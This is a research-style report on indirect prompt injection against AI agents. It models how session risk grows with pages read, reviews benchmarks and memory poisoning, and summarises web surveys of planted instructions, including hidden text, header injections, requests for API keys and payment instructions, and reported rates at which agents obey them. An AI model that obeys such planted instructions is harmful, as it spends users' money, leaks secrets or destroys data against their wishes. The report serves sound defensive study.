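# How an AI agent's exposure to malicious instructions grows with the amount it reads

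## What an agent reads and how a hidden instruction can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or searching a mailbox, reads the result, and chooses again until it judges the task complete. People use agents to compare products, book travel, answer email and write software, and much of what agents read during these tasks comes from strangers. Anyone who can write on a web page, in an email or in a shared file can include text addressed to the agent. When someone plants an instruction there to make the agent act against its user's wishes, security researchers call it an *indirect prompt injection* ("injection" for short), and attackers have already planted real ones online.

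The more an agent reads, the more chances it has to encounter an injection. It is less obvious whether an agent that has been reading for hours also becomes more likely to obey an injection it encounters. The two effects are easy to confuse because either would lead to more hijacked agents in longer sessions.

### A session of thirty pages

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare quiet hotels in Lisbon and book the best one for three nights. Before the user types anything, the agent's *context* (all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action) already holds the developer's standing instructions. Developers measure text in tokens, which are pieces of words that average roughly four characters in English. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the standing instructions take about 4,200 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. The user's request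 might add 100 more.

Then the loop starts. The model writes a short note on what it will do next and a *tool call*, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. This tool call gives the address of a hotel page. The software fetches the page, extracts its text and appends that text to the context. The model then receives the whole context again, which now contains the standing instructions, the request, its own note and tool call, and the page. Its next decision, based on all of this text, might be to open the hotel's reviews or to try the next hotel.

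The page usually stays where the software put it. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a conversation keeps its previous turns completely, and the context grows linearly as turns accumulate. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation gives a size of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, and sets no default limit on how many pages the agent may fetch. If the agent also writes 150 tokens of its own at each step (an assumption, and probably a low one), the hotel session looks like this:

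| Pages read | Tokens written by strangers | Tokens in the whole context | Strangers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,300 | 0% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 6,950 | 36% |
| 5 | 12,500 | 17,550 | 71% |
| 10 | 25,000 | 30,800 | 81% |
| 30 | 75,000 | 83,800 | 89% |

By the end, the user's own request makes up about one token in 840. (Descriptions of the available tools would add to the developer's side. With 4,000 tokens of them, the last figure in the table drops from 89% to 85%.)

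The share of untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, rises quickly and then levels off. In this example it could never pass 94%, however many pages the agent opened, because the agent adds a little text of its own for every page it reads. The amount of untrusted content keeps rising in a straight line, and it affects the chance of meeting an injection more than the share does. Between page ten and page thirty, the share rises by only eight points, but twenty more pages by different authors give attackers twenty more opportunities.

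Pages vary widely in size. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page is about 25,000 tokens and a research paper PDF is about 125,000. Thirty large documentation pages could therefore add 750,000 tokens, compared with 75,000 for thirty average pages.

The model also processes its whole context again at every step, so an injection on the third page is still part of its input when it makes its thirtieth decision. The agent can therefore act on an injection many steps after first reading it.

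### Why the model cannot reliably set the instruction aside

Suppose a guest review on the seventeenth page contains a sentence telling the agent to reserve a particular expensive hotel. The attacker could plant it by posting a review, without breaking into the website. A human reader would probably find the sentence strange and ignore it. The model has to make the same judgement, but it receives both the user's request and the stranger's review as tokens in a single sequence.

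Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a study of shopping agents, write the loop out formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a web page, and the history up to that point is

$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$$

where $x$ is the user's task and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the agent's earlier actions. The next action is a function of this history, $a_t = A(h_t)$. The function has one input. There is no separate channel for $x$, which appears once in the history while the observations pile up behind it. As Wang and colleagues put it, the agent "has no reliable mechanism" for treating the user's words as instruction and the page's words as data, so that directives from either source compete for control of the next action.

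Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers solved the problem by sending commands and data through separate channels. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) makes this comparison and notes that language models have no equivalent boundary. Anthropic's interface does label a fetched page as the result of a tool call, so Rijo's claim that nothing in the sequence distinguishes the developer's orders from other material is a little too strong. But the label does not prevent the model from following instructions in the page. Developers can also train a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's request and both above third-party text, as OpenAI researchers proposed in April 2024. Rijo seems right that such a ranking is only a preference and does not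 separate instructions from data.

Because the defense is a learned tendency, it fails with some probability. The same agent may ignore one injection and obey another that differs only in wording.

By Rijo's account, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. In those early cases the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker never touches the victim's system and plants the instruction in material that the model will later retrieve. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser and took in instructions there even when the text was invisible to the user. They also described two-stage injections,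 in which a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. An injection can thus be as small as a single sentence among the 75,000 tokens of the hotel session.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues mostly described attacks on systems that searched and wrote text. An agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card can send email and spend money, and its user may not notice. Wang and colleagues recorded separately whether the attacker's goal was met and whether the user's task was disrupted. They found many runs in which the attack succeeded while the shopping task continued more or less normally.

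### Meeting an injection and obeying it

Researchers usually report results as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test runs in which the attacker achieved the goal. This rate has at least two parts, and a made-up example shows why that matters.

In a hypothetical 1,000 runs of the hotel task, one injected review is somewhere among the pages that the agent might open. The agent opens the page with the review in 400 runs and books the attacker's hotel in 100 of those. The ASR is 10% over all runs and 25% over the runs in which the agent read the injection. Both figures are correct, so a reader who doesn't know which runs the researchers counted could be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

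With a longer task, the agent might open more pages and reach the injected review in 800 runs instead of 400. If it obeys the review at the same rate as before, 200 attacks succeed and the ASR over all runs doubles to 20%, even though the agent is no easier to redirect.

*Exposure* is the chance that the agent reads at least one injection during a session. It is 40% in the shorter task and 80% in the longer one. *Susceptibility* is the chance that the agent carries out an injection it has read, which is 25% in both tasks. Together they determine the *session risk*, the chance that at least one injection succeeds during the session. With a single injection, session risk is exposure multiplied by susceptibility. With several, the formula is slightly longer.

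Two test environments come up again and again in this field, and they treat exposure differently.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each attacker instruction is placed in a field that an outsider could edit, such as the text of a review. Each test starts just after a tool has returned the injected text and records what the agent does next, so the agent does no browsing of its own.

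*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each of its 629 security cases pairs one of 97 user tasks with an attacker's goal. The agent chooses its own tool calls, and a program then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether, for example, a user who wanted the cheapest top-rated hotel in London was booked into the most expensive one in Paris.

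InjecAgent therefore fixes exposure at 100%, so its attack success rate (ASR) is a fairly direct estimate of susceptibility. The rate still depends on the attack. An agent built on GPT-4 obeyed in 24% of cases when the injection was a plain instruction, and in 47% when Zhan and colleagues put a stock phrase before it to reinforce it. Their main figures also exclude runs with malformed output from the denominator.

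AgentDojo's ASR is more of a mixture of exposure and susceptibility. Debenedetti and colleagues placed injections where the agent would have to look to solve the task, so exposure is high, but an agent that strays from the task may never read the injection and so appear safe. The attackers' goals take anywhere from one step to twenty, so a weak model may also try to follow the injection and fail. Debenedetti and colleagues give this as one likely reason why the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. Susceptibility, as defined above, includes this ability to complete the attacker's goal, so a low value can mean that the agent is cautious or that it lacks the skill.

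AgentDojo is still widely used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 pairings of task and attack, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to test 13 models from six providers. It is less useful for studying long sessions, because the user tasks in its first version involve at most about 7,000 tokens of data. That is less than three average web pages, and under a tenth of what the agent reads in the hotel session.

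### How long sessions have become

Thirty average pages is a small session by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists a *context window*, the maximum size of the context, of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's two latest models. Up to 922,000 of these can be input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, which is enough for nearly 350 web pages at the rate of the hotel session. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September, has a window of one million tokens. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* advertises the Gemini 4 Carbon model for autonomous multi-step agents, with output alone of up to a million tokens.

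Sessions now last longer, too. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation describes the model working autonomously on multi-day tasks and delegating parts of them to other agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes the example of a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. However, a session's length is a poor guide to its exposure. An agent comparing hotels for ten minutes reads almost entirely text written by strangers, while one that works on a mathematical proof for a day may read mostly its own files.

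A long session can also outgrow the context window. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks, which is more than its context can hold at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one way to make room, called *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Developers can instead clear old tool results by rule, or have the agent filter a page before its text enters the context.

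With these methods, the total amount the agent has read since the session began can differ from the amount in its context now, though the two were the same in the hotel example. Exposure depends on the total. If the agent read an injection on page 17, it was exposed even if page 17 is later deleted, and a summary written while the injection was still in the context may carry its influence forward. With long-term memory, the influence can outlast the session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory during a routine search and affects an unrelated session weeks later. If susceptibility depends on length at all, it seems more likely to depend on the length of the context when the agent makes a decision than on the total read.

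The length of an agent's context may affect how susceptible it is to injected instructions. Anthropic says in its guide to context windows that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as *context rot*. But that alone doesn't show whether a longer context makes an agent more or less susceptible. A model that loses track of its user's request might be easier to redirect, but it might equally lose track of the injection, which is one sentence in many pages.

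Two questions need different kinds of evidence. The first is how the chance of encountering an injection rises with the amount an agent reads. The second is whether a longer context or a harder task makes the agent more likely to follow an injection it encounters.

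## The probability of at least one successful injection in a session

In the hotel example, a single review carried an injection. On the open web, any page might carry one, so the agent takes a small risk with every page it opens. A short formula gives the combined risk, provided that each page's risk is independent of the others.

### The basic formula

Suppose that a share $r$ of pages carries an injection, and that the agent obeys an injection it reads with probability $s$. Each page then leads to a successful attack with probability $rs$ and passes harmlessly with probability $1 - rs$. If the pages are independent, meaning that the outcome on one gives no information about the outcome on another, all $n$ pages pass harmlessly with probability $(1 - rs)^n$. The session risk $R$ is the chance that at least one does not:

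$$R = 1 - (1 - rs)^n$$

While $nrs$ is small, $R$ is very close to $nrs$, because two successes in the same session are rare, so doubling the number of pages roughly doubles the risk. As $nrs$ grows, $R$ grows more slowly than $nrs$, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Let $r$ be 1 in 1,000 and $s$ be 2%, both invented values. This $r$ is far above the rate of roughly one page in 124,000 that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found with a keyword search of 1.2 billion URLs.

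| Pages read | Exposure | Session risk | Shortcut $nrs$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 18% | 20% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 86% | 200% |

Exposure gets close to 100% long before session risk does. An agent that reads 10,000 pages will encounter about ten injections and is almost certain to encounter at least one, but it still has an 82% chance of resisting them all. (At 2,500 tokens a page, that is 25 million tokens, or about 25 full context windows.)

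A 0.2% risk per session may seem acceptable to one user, but a company that runs a million sessions of 100 pages each should expect about 2,000 of them to be compromised. According to *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for autonomous agents, even moderate attack success rates add up to substantial risk as autonomous interactions become more frequent. False alarms from a filter that screens each page add up in the same way.

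Suppose the company instead divides the same 100 million pages into 10,000 sessions of 10,000 pages. About 1,800 sessions are then compromised, some more than once. The expected number of successful injections is 2,000 in both cases, so splitting a long job into short sessions doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks unless it also changes $r$ or $s$. It may, however, limit the damage from each one.

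The expected number of successful injections in a session is $nrs$, even if the pages are not independent. Session risk can never exceed this number, because every compromised session contains at least one success. If successes tend to occur together, the same number of them falls in fewer sessions, so the session risk is lower than the formula gives.

### Agents that save what they read

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) apply the same formula to agents with long-term memory in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that most earlier work treated an injection as something that succeeds or fails within one task. An injection in saved notes can outlast its session, so the count of pages no longer restarts with each new task.

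Xu and colleagues define $p_w$ as the probability, per interaction, that untrusted content both reaches the agent's permanent store and remains available for later retrieval. If $N(t)$ is the number of interactions with outside content up to time $t$, the chance of at least one poisoned entry is

$$1 - (1 - p_w)^{N(t)}$$

For any fixed $p_w$ above zero, this approaches certainty as the agent keeps working. (Their definition covers all untrusted content, most of which is harmless. To get the chance of a *poisoned* entry, $p_w$ has to count malicious content only.)

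With an invented $p_w$ of 1 in 50,000 and 100 interactions a day, the chance of at least one poisoned entry reaches about 52% after a year. Xu and colleagues state that such a result assumes the trials are independent and nobody detects or deletes a bad entry. They call it a conditional model rather than an estimate of risk in real deployments, where deletion, filters on retrieval and checks on what enters the store would all reduce the risk.

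Deleting old entries makes a large difference. If the software erased every entry after 30 days, only the last 3,000 interactions would matter, and the chance that the store holds a poisoned entry on a given day would stay near 6%. For an attack to succeed, the agent must also retrieve the poisoned entry and obey it. But one entry that the agent retrieves often could redirect many sessions.

### Related pages and repeated copies

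Real injections cluster on a small number of hosts. The 9,676 injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main crawl came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, an average of 34 pages per host. The pages an agent reads on one site therefore can't be treated as independent random samples of the whole web.

In an extreme case, $r$ is still 1 in 1,000, but one site in a thousand has an injection on every page and the other sites have none. An agent that reads 100 pages, all on one site, then has a 0.1% chance of encountering any injection, compared with 9.5% when injected pages are scattered at random. If it lands on the bad site, it reads 100 injections. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the overall session risk is 0.09%, less than half the original 0.2%.

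Those 100 injections may also be copies of the same text. If the agent always responded to a given text in the same way, the other 99 copies would add no risk, and the session risk would fall to 0.002%. The average number of obeyed injections per session is the same in all these cases.

Real agents probably fall in between, since a model's output usually varies a little from run to run. Suppose that only one wording in five can work on a particular agent, and that such a wording succeeds 10% of the time. The average $s$ is still 2%. Ten injections with different wordings have an 18% chance of at least one success, while ten copies of a single wording have a 13% chance. With 100 injections, the figures are 87% and 20%. More copies can't raise the second figure above 20%, because four times in five the attacker has chosen a wording that doesn't work.

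Copied injections seem to be common. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections in their study by wording and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template appeared on 548 pages of a single host.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, estimated the probability that at least one of ten injection attempts would succeed against a small open model that obeyed the most effective type of injection about half the time. The probability was 99.6% if the attempts were independent and 93.6% if they all used the same prompt. This is weak evidence on the size of the difference, because the estimate rests on 24 samples and the two uncertainty ranges overlap.

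Copies can also link different users' sessions. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which "compromises every agent that summarizes it". If $s$ is 2% and the outcomes are independent, about 20 of the thousand agents would obey, and the number would rarely be below 10 or above 30. If all the agents responded identically, there would be a 98% chance that none obeyed and a 2% chance that all did. The average is 20 in both cases, but a company prepared for 20 incidents may not be able to handle a thousand at once.

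### Agents and sessions that differ

Susceptibility also varies between agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models in a public competition. Because of this variation, putting an average $s$ into the formula overstates the total.

Suppose nine agents in ten never obey an injection and the tenth obeys 20% of the time, so the average is again 2%.

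| Injections read | Every agent at 2% | One agent in ten at 20%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The vulnerable agents fall early, and further injections mostly reach agents that can resist them. The general reason is that each additional injection adds less to the risk than the one before, and this slowdown is strongest where $s$ is high. In symbols, the chance of resisting $k$ injections is $(1 - s)^k$, a curve that bends upward in $s$, so its average over different agents is at least as large as its value at the average agent:

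$$E[(1 - s)^k] \ge (1 - E[s])^k$$

The inequality applies to the group of agents as a whole. If a user's agent is the one in ten with an $s$ of 20%, it has an 89% chance of being compromised after ten injections, however resistant other people's agents are.

Agents needn't come in only two kinds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models repeated attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful output. It gives each case its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If susceptibility to injections follows such a curve, an agent resists $k$ injections with probability

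$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 4.9$, the average success rate is still 2%, and most agents have rates close to zero. The probability of at least one success is then 11% after ten injections and 27% after 100.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this slowdown in data on mathematics problems and on harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems or requests, that chance usually fell much more slowly, as a power law. The exception was a model whose success rates lacked the long tail of near-zero values. So the slowdown depends on how many cases have a near-zero success rate, which an average success rate doesn't reveal.

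Attacks on agents show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated a more extreme case from a set of 13 tasks, with a program outside the model checking its tool calls. The attacker's success rate was 23% after one, three and ten attempts, as it would be if the attack always succeeded on three of the tasks and never on the other ten.

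### Pages that the attacker chooses

The dependence described so far lowers the session risk for a given $r$. But attackers can raise $r$ for the tasks they care about by placing injections where agents are likely to look.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this by giving three open-source research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. For each agent and topic, they picked the page open to public contributions, often a Reddit thread, that the agent had retrieved most frequently. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, so that nothing false appeared on the real web. The added text was a recommendation, not a command, but an agent also has to retrieve a malicious command before it can obey it.

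One altered page reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. One page is a negligible share of the web, so a value of $r$ measured across the whole web would be almost useless for estimating the risk to someone asking about these topics. Exposure was near zero on two topics about dietary supplements, because few public pages appeared repeatedly across different questions.

Zhang and colleagues also separated exposure from its effect. No report mentioned the invented product unless the agent had retrieved the altered text, so

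$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

where $E$ means that the text reached the agent and $M$ that the report mentioned the product. For the agent Co-STORM, exposure was 60.6% and the chance of a mention after exposure was 50.6%, which multiply to about 31%.

Altering more pages helped the attacker less than it would have if the chances of reading each page were independent. Altering three pages or a whole section of a site, instead of one page, raised Co-STORM's exposure only from 61% to about 66%. Three independent pages with a 61% chance each would have given 94%. The second and third pages were less popular than the first, which explains part of the gap. Another part is probably that questions that didn't lead Co-STORM to the first page tended not to lead it to the others either.

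Attackers can also write text that the search system is more likely to retrieve. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search a document collection by comparing numerical representations of meaning. These systems rarely retrieved ordinary injections in response to natural questions. Adding a fragment designed to match a target question raised the retrieval rate to nearly 100% across 11 benchmarks, for as little as $0.21 per question.

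If one of the 30 pages in the illustrative session is a popular thread with a 60% chance of carrying an injection, and the other 29 stay at 1 in 1,000, the session risk with $s$ at 2% rises from 0.06% to about 1.3%. The thread adds as much risk as 600 ordinary pages. For a targeted topic, the risk can therefore depend far more on which pages the agent reads than on how many.

### A separate term for each page

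If pages differ, each needs its own values. Let $r_i$ be the chance that the $i$-th page carries an injection and $s_i$ the chance that the agent obeys an injection it reads there. Then

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - r_i s_i)$$

The product sign means multiplying together the terms for all $n$ pages. This version allows susceptibility to rise or fall during the session. Because an injection can take effect many steps after the agent reads it, $s_i$ includes any effect up to the end of the session. An injection on an early page may have a higher $s_i$ simply because more steps remain in which it can take effect.

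Three invented cases, all with $r$ constant at 1 in 1,000, show how changes in $s$ would affect the session risk. In the first, $s$ is always 2%. In the second, it rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the first 100 pages and continues to 5% by page 200. In the third, it falls steadily from 3% to 1% over the first 100 pages and stays there. After 100 pages, the session risk is 0.2% in every case, because $s$ averages 2% in each. After 200 pages, it is 0.4% if $s$ is constant, 0.6% if it rises and 0.3% if it falls. A test that covered only the first 100 pages and reported a single total could not distinguish the three cases.

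The formula is also exact when pages are dependent, provided $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the chances *given that no earlier injection has succeeded*. But a decline in $s_i$ is then harder to interpret. In the group where one agent in ten obeys 20% of the time and the rest never obey, the average susceptibility is 2% for the first injection. Among the agents that have resisted ten injections, only about 1% are vulnerable, so the average has dropped to 0.24%, even though no agent has become more careful.

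### What researchers would need to measure

The easiest quantity to record is $n$, since the agent's software can log every page it fetches. A useful log would include pages later removed from the context and the site each page came from, so that 100 pages from one site don't count as 100 independent sources.

$r_i$ should be estimated from the pages that agents read during a given kind of task. A survey of the whole web gives pages that no agent will open the same weight as pages that agents do open. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, and higher rates for some topics, such as job listings and shopping, than for banking or air travel. An agent searching for job listings would need a different $r$ from one checking bank fees.

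Estimates of $s_i$ should count only runs in which the agent read the injection. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) keeps an exact record of what the model saw in each run, because an attack page may not appear in the search results, or may appear without the malicious text. A simpler method is to guarantee exposure, as InjecAgent does. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) does the same for search agents by assuming that every search on the targeted topic returns at least one of the attacker's pages.

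Mixing the two quantities can create a false trend. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), each one-step delay in the injection cut the odds of success to about a third, largely because more of the short tasks ended before the agent reached the injection.

Anthropic calculates its success rate for browser agents over the attacks each model encountered, so the rate estimates $s$. The company writes that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The size of that risk depends on how many injections the agent reads. If each injection has an independent 1% chance of success, 69 of them give an even chance of at least one success.

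Researchers would also have to measure dependence directly, by showing an agent several copies of one injection in some runs and several different injections in others. Publishing the results for each agent, task and wording would let readers see whether an average success rate of 2% includes a few cases in which the injection nearly always works.

Measuring the product $rs$ directly would take a very large test. With the illustrative values, a researcher would need about 150,000 ordinary pages without a successful injection to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per page is no higher than 1 in 50,000. Estimating $s$ separately, with a margin of error of half a percentage point, would take only about 3,000 independent runs with guaranteed exposure. To learn whether $s$ changes with length, the researcher would have to repeat those runs at each length of interest.

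Statistical forecasting may reduce the amount of testing needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of a set of queries was to produce a harmful response, and used the largest of these probabilities to predict failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases in the rest. Neither method was designed for injections, and both rely on future queries resembling the tested ones. An attacker who studies an agent's defenses has good reason to write injections that differ from those tested.

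## Field surveys of injected instructions on the web

So far this report has used an invented value of 1 in 1,000 for $r$, the share of pages that carry an injection. Researchers who want a measured value usually turn to Common Crawl, a free archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Anyone can search it and check someone else's count. But the archive holds only pages, so it can show that an injection was online but not whether any agent read it.

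Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 crawl. In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's security researchers compared several monthly crawls. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, covers only the headers in a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* and a Signals Corps follow-up both cover llms.txt files, which some site owners publish as a guide for AI systems.

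| Survey | Material searched | Injections found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages of 285 hosts |
| Google | Several crawls of 2–3 billion pages each | No counts; malicious cases rose 32% in three months |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses | 30 sites |
| Signals Corps follow-up | llms.txt files of 113,457 sites | 2 sites |
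| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files | "A few" files |

These counts use different units. One site can send thousands of responses, so dividing Andrews's 30 sites by 217 million responses would give a meaningless number. Khodayari and colleagues give totals for both pages and hosts (roughly, websites), which yield rates of one page in 124,000, as mentioned earlier, and one host in 87,000.

Even within the crawl data, the results depend heavily on whether one counts pages or hosts. Comments and other posts by visitors account for 1.3% of the injected pages but 28% of the hosts with injections, because each of these hosts has only one or two affected pages.

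An agent that opened 30 random pages from this crawl per session would find an injection in about one session in 4,100. It would have to open about 86,000 pages to have a 50% chance of finding one.

### What the injections ask for

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in the crawl. Another 18% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 2% were in visitors' posts. The last two groups pose more risk to an agent comparing hotels, because they let a stranger put an instruction on a site that the user trusts. These two groups account for 2,185 pages, or about one in 550,000.

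To study the injections' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They had searched these two sources for known phrases, so the larger collection can't be used to estimate how common injections are. One injection can have several aims. More than half are meant to spoil the output of whatever system reads them, for example by making it return random numbers. About 4,100 contain objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors, typically by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Some 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

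Many of these would not count as injections in the strict sense of an instruction meant to turn an agent against its user. A request that AI companies not train on a biography takes nothing from the user. A demand for random numbers ruins the user's summary but doesn't cost them money.

Google's researchers found a similar mixture of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. They also found a few attempts at data theft, which were mostly crude. Several instructions told AI systems to delete the files on the user's machine, but the researchers considered these unlikely to work. Andrews classed 22 of the 30 sites with injections in their headers as pranks.

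Reports from security companies that monitor threats for their customers are more alarming. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Forcepoint, April 2026) describes ten live pages found through phrases such as "If you are an LLM". One contains complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Others contain instructions to reveal an API key (a password for software services), delete what appears to be a backup folder, or donate through a payment link. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) that the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6% of detections), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderators (9.5%).

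Sewani's ten cases come with no sample size, so they can show that an aim exists but not how common it is. Some also look less criminal than the headline suggests. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. The page with the request for an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in security puzzles, so it may well be part of one.

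The companies' lists also overlap, so adding up their cases would count some sites twice. The page with the $5,000 PayPal instruction appears in both Sewani's and Unit 42's reports. A supposed running blog on Unit 42's list is also among the sites that the security company Zscaler linked to a payment scam.

### Which injections reach the model

An injection in a page's source code poses no risk to an agent whose software discards that part of the page. In Khodayari and colleagues' crawl data, 45% of the injections were in headers, so they could affect only an agent whose browsing tool passes headers on to the model. Claude Code did so in Andrews's tests during everyday jobs such as checking whether a site was online. The models ignored the instructions by default, but obeyed in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

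In a small test, Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions, five of them hidden. Four reached the model, including the visible one. The tools that extract text from a page ignore its visual styling, so they included white text on a white background and text that the styling told browsers not to display. The instructions in a code comment and an image description did not reach the model.

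Extraction of this kind would remove most of the injections in the larger collection. Only 4,608 of the 15,387 (30%) were in ordinary page elements, and the rest were in headers, comments, page metadata and structured data for search engines. An agent that reads the full source code would receive more of them. An agent that works from screenshots would receive far fewer, because browsers showed only about 5% of the injections in page elements when Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages.

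An agent's base rate therefore depends on its software as well as on the web, and the rate at which injections reach a particular model could be several times lower than the rate in the crawl.

### What the searches miss

All the large surveys begin with a search for telltale phrases, and most of the matches are not injections. Khodayari and colleagues started from 3,963 phrases and confirmed 43% of the matches in the crawl. The share was only 29% when counted by host, because many sites discuss prompt injection without attempting it. Google's researchers also got false matches from security articles and research papers. They used Gemini to judge whether the suspicious text belonged to the page's subject, then checked the results by hand. Unit 42's article opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses, and a crude detector could easily count that directive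 as an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as genuine without checking its context. This is probably safe for a phrase as specific as an order to ignore previous instructions, but not for a looser search. Andrews calculated that a detector relying on header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites.

Missed injections are harder to count. A guest review that politely tells booking assistants to reserve a particular hotel might contain none of the 3,963 search phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task, but they searched mostly for phrases that do this, so the figure is weak evidence of how common subtler attempts are. Their search would also miss instructions inside images, most instructions in other languages and deliberately disguised text. They call their result a lower bound for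 this reason.

Common Crawl also leaves out much of what agents read, including email, private documents, company chat, pages behind a login and most social media. A rate measured on the public web can't be applied to a mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can send a message.

A site can also show different text to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Those sites might give the crawler the same text they give an agent. But an attacker who can recognize one company's agent could show the injection only to that agent, and the archive would contain only the harmless version.

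### Whether injections are becoming more common

The best-known measure of change comes from Google, which reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but the increase, though plausible, is too uncertain to project forward. Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The crawls also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google does not say whether the researchers corrected for this.

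Khodayari and colleagues retrieved older copies of the injected pages from the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. This figure is not enough to calculate how much the total grew in that year, because the sample left out pages that had removed an injection before October 2025. Removals seem to be frequent. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in page elements were gone, often because a listing had expired or someone had changed a form.

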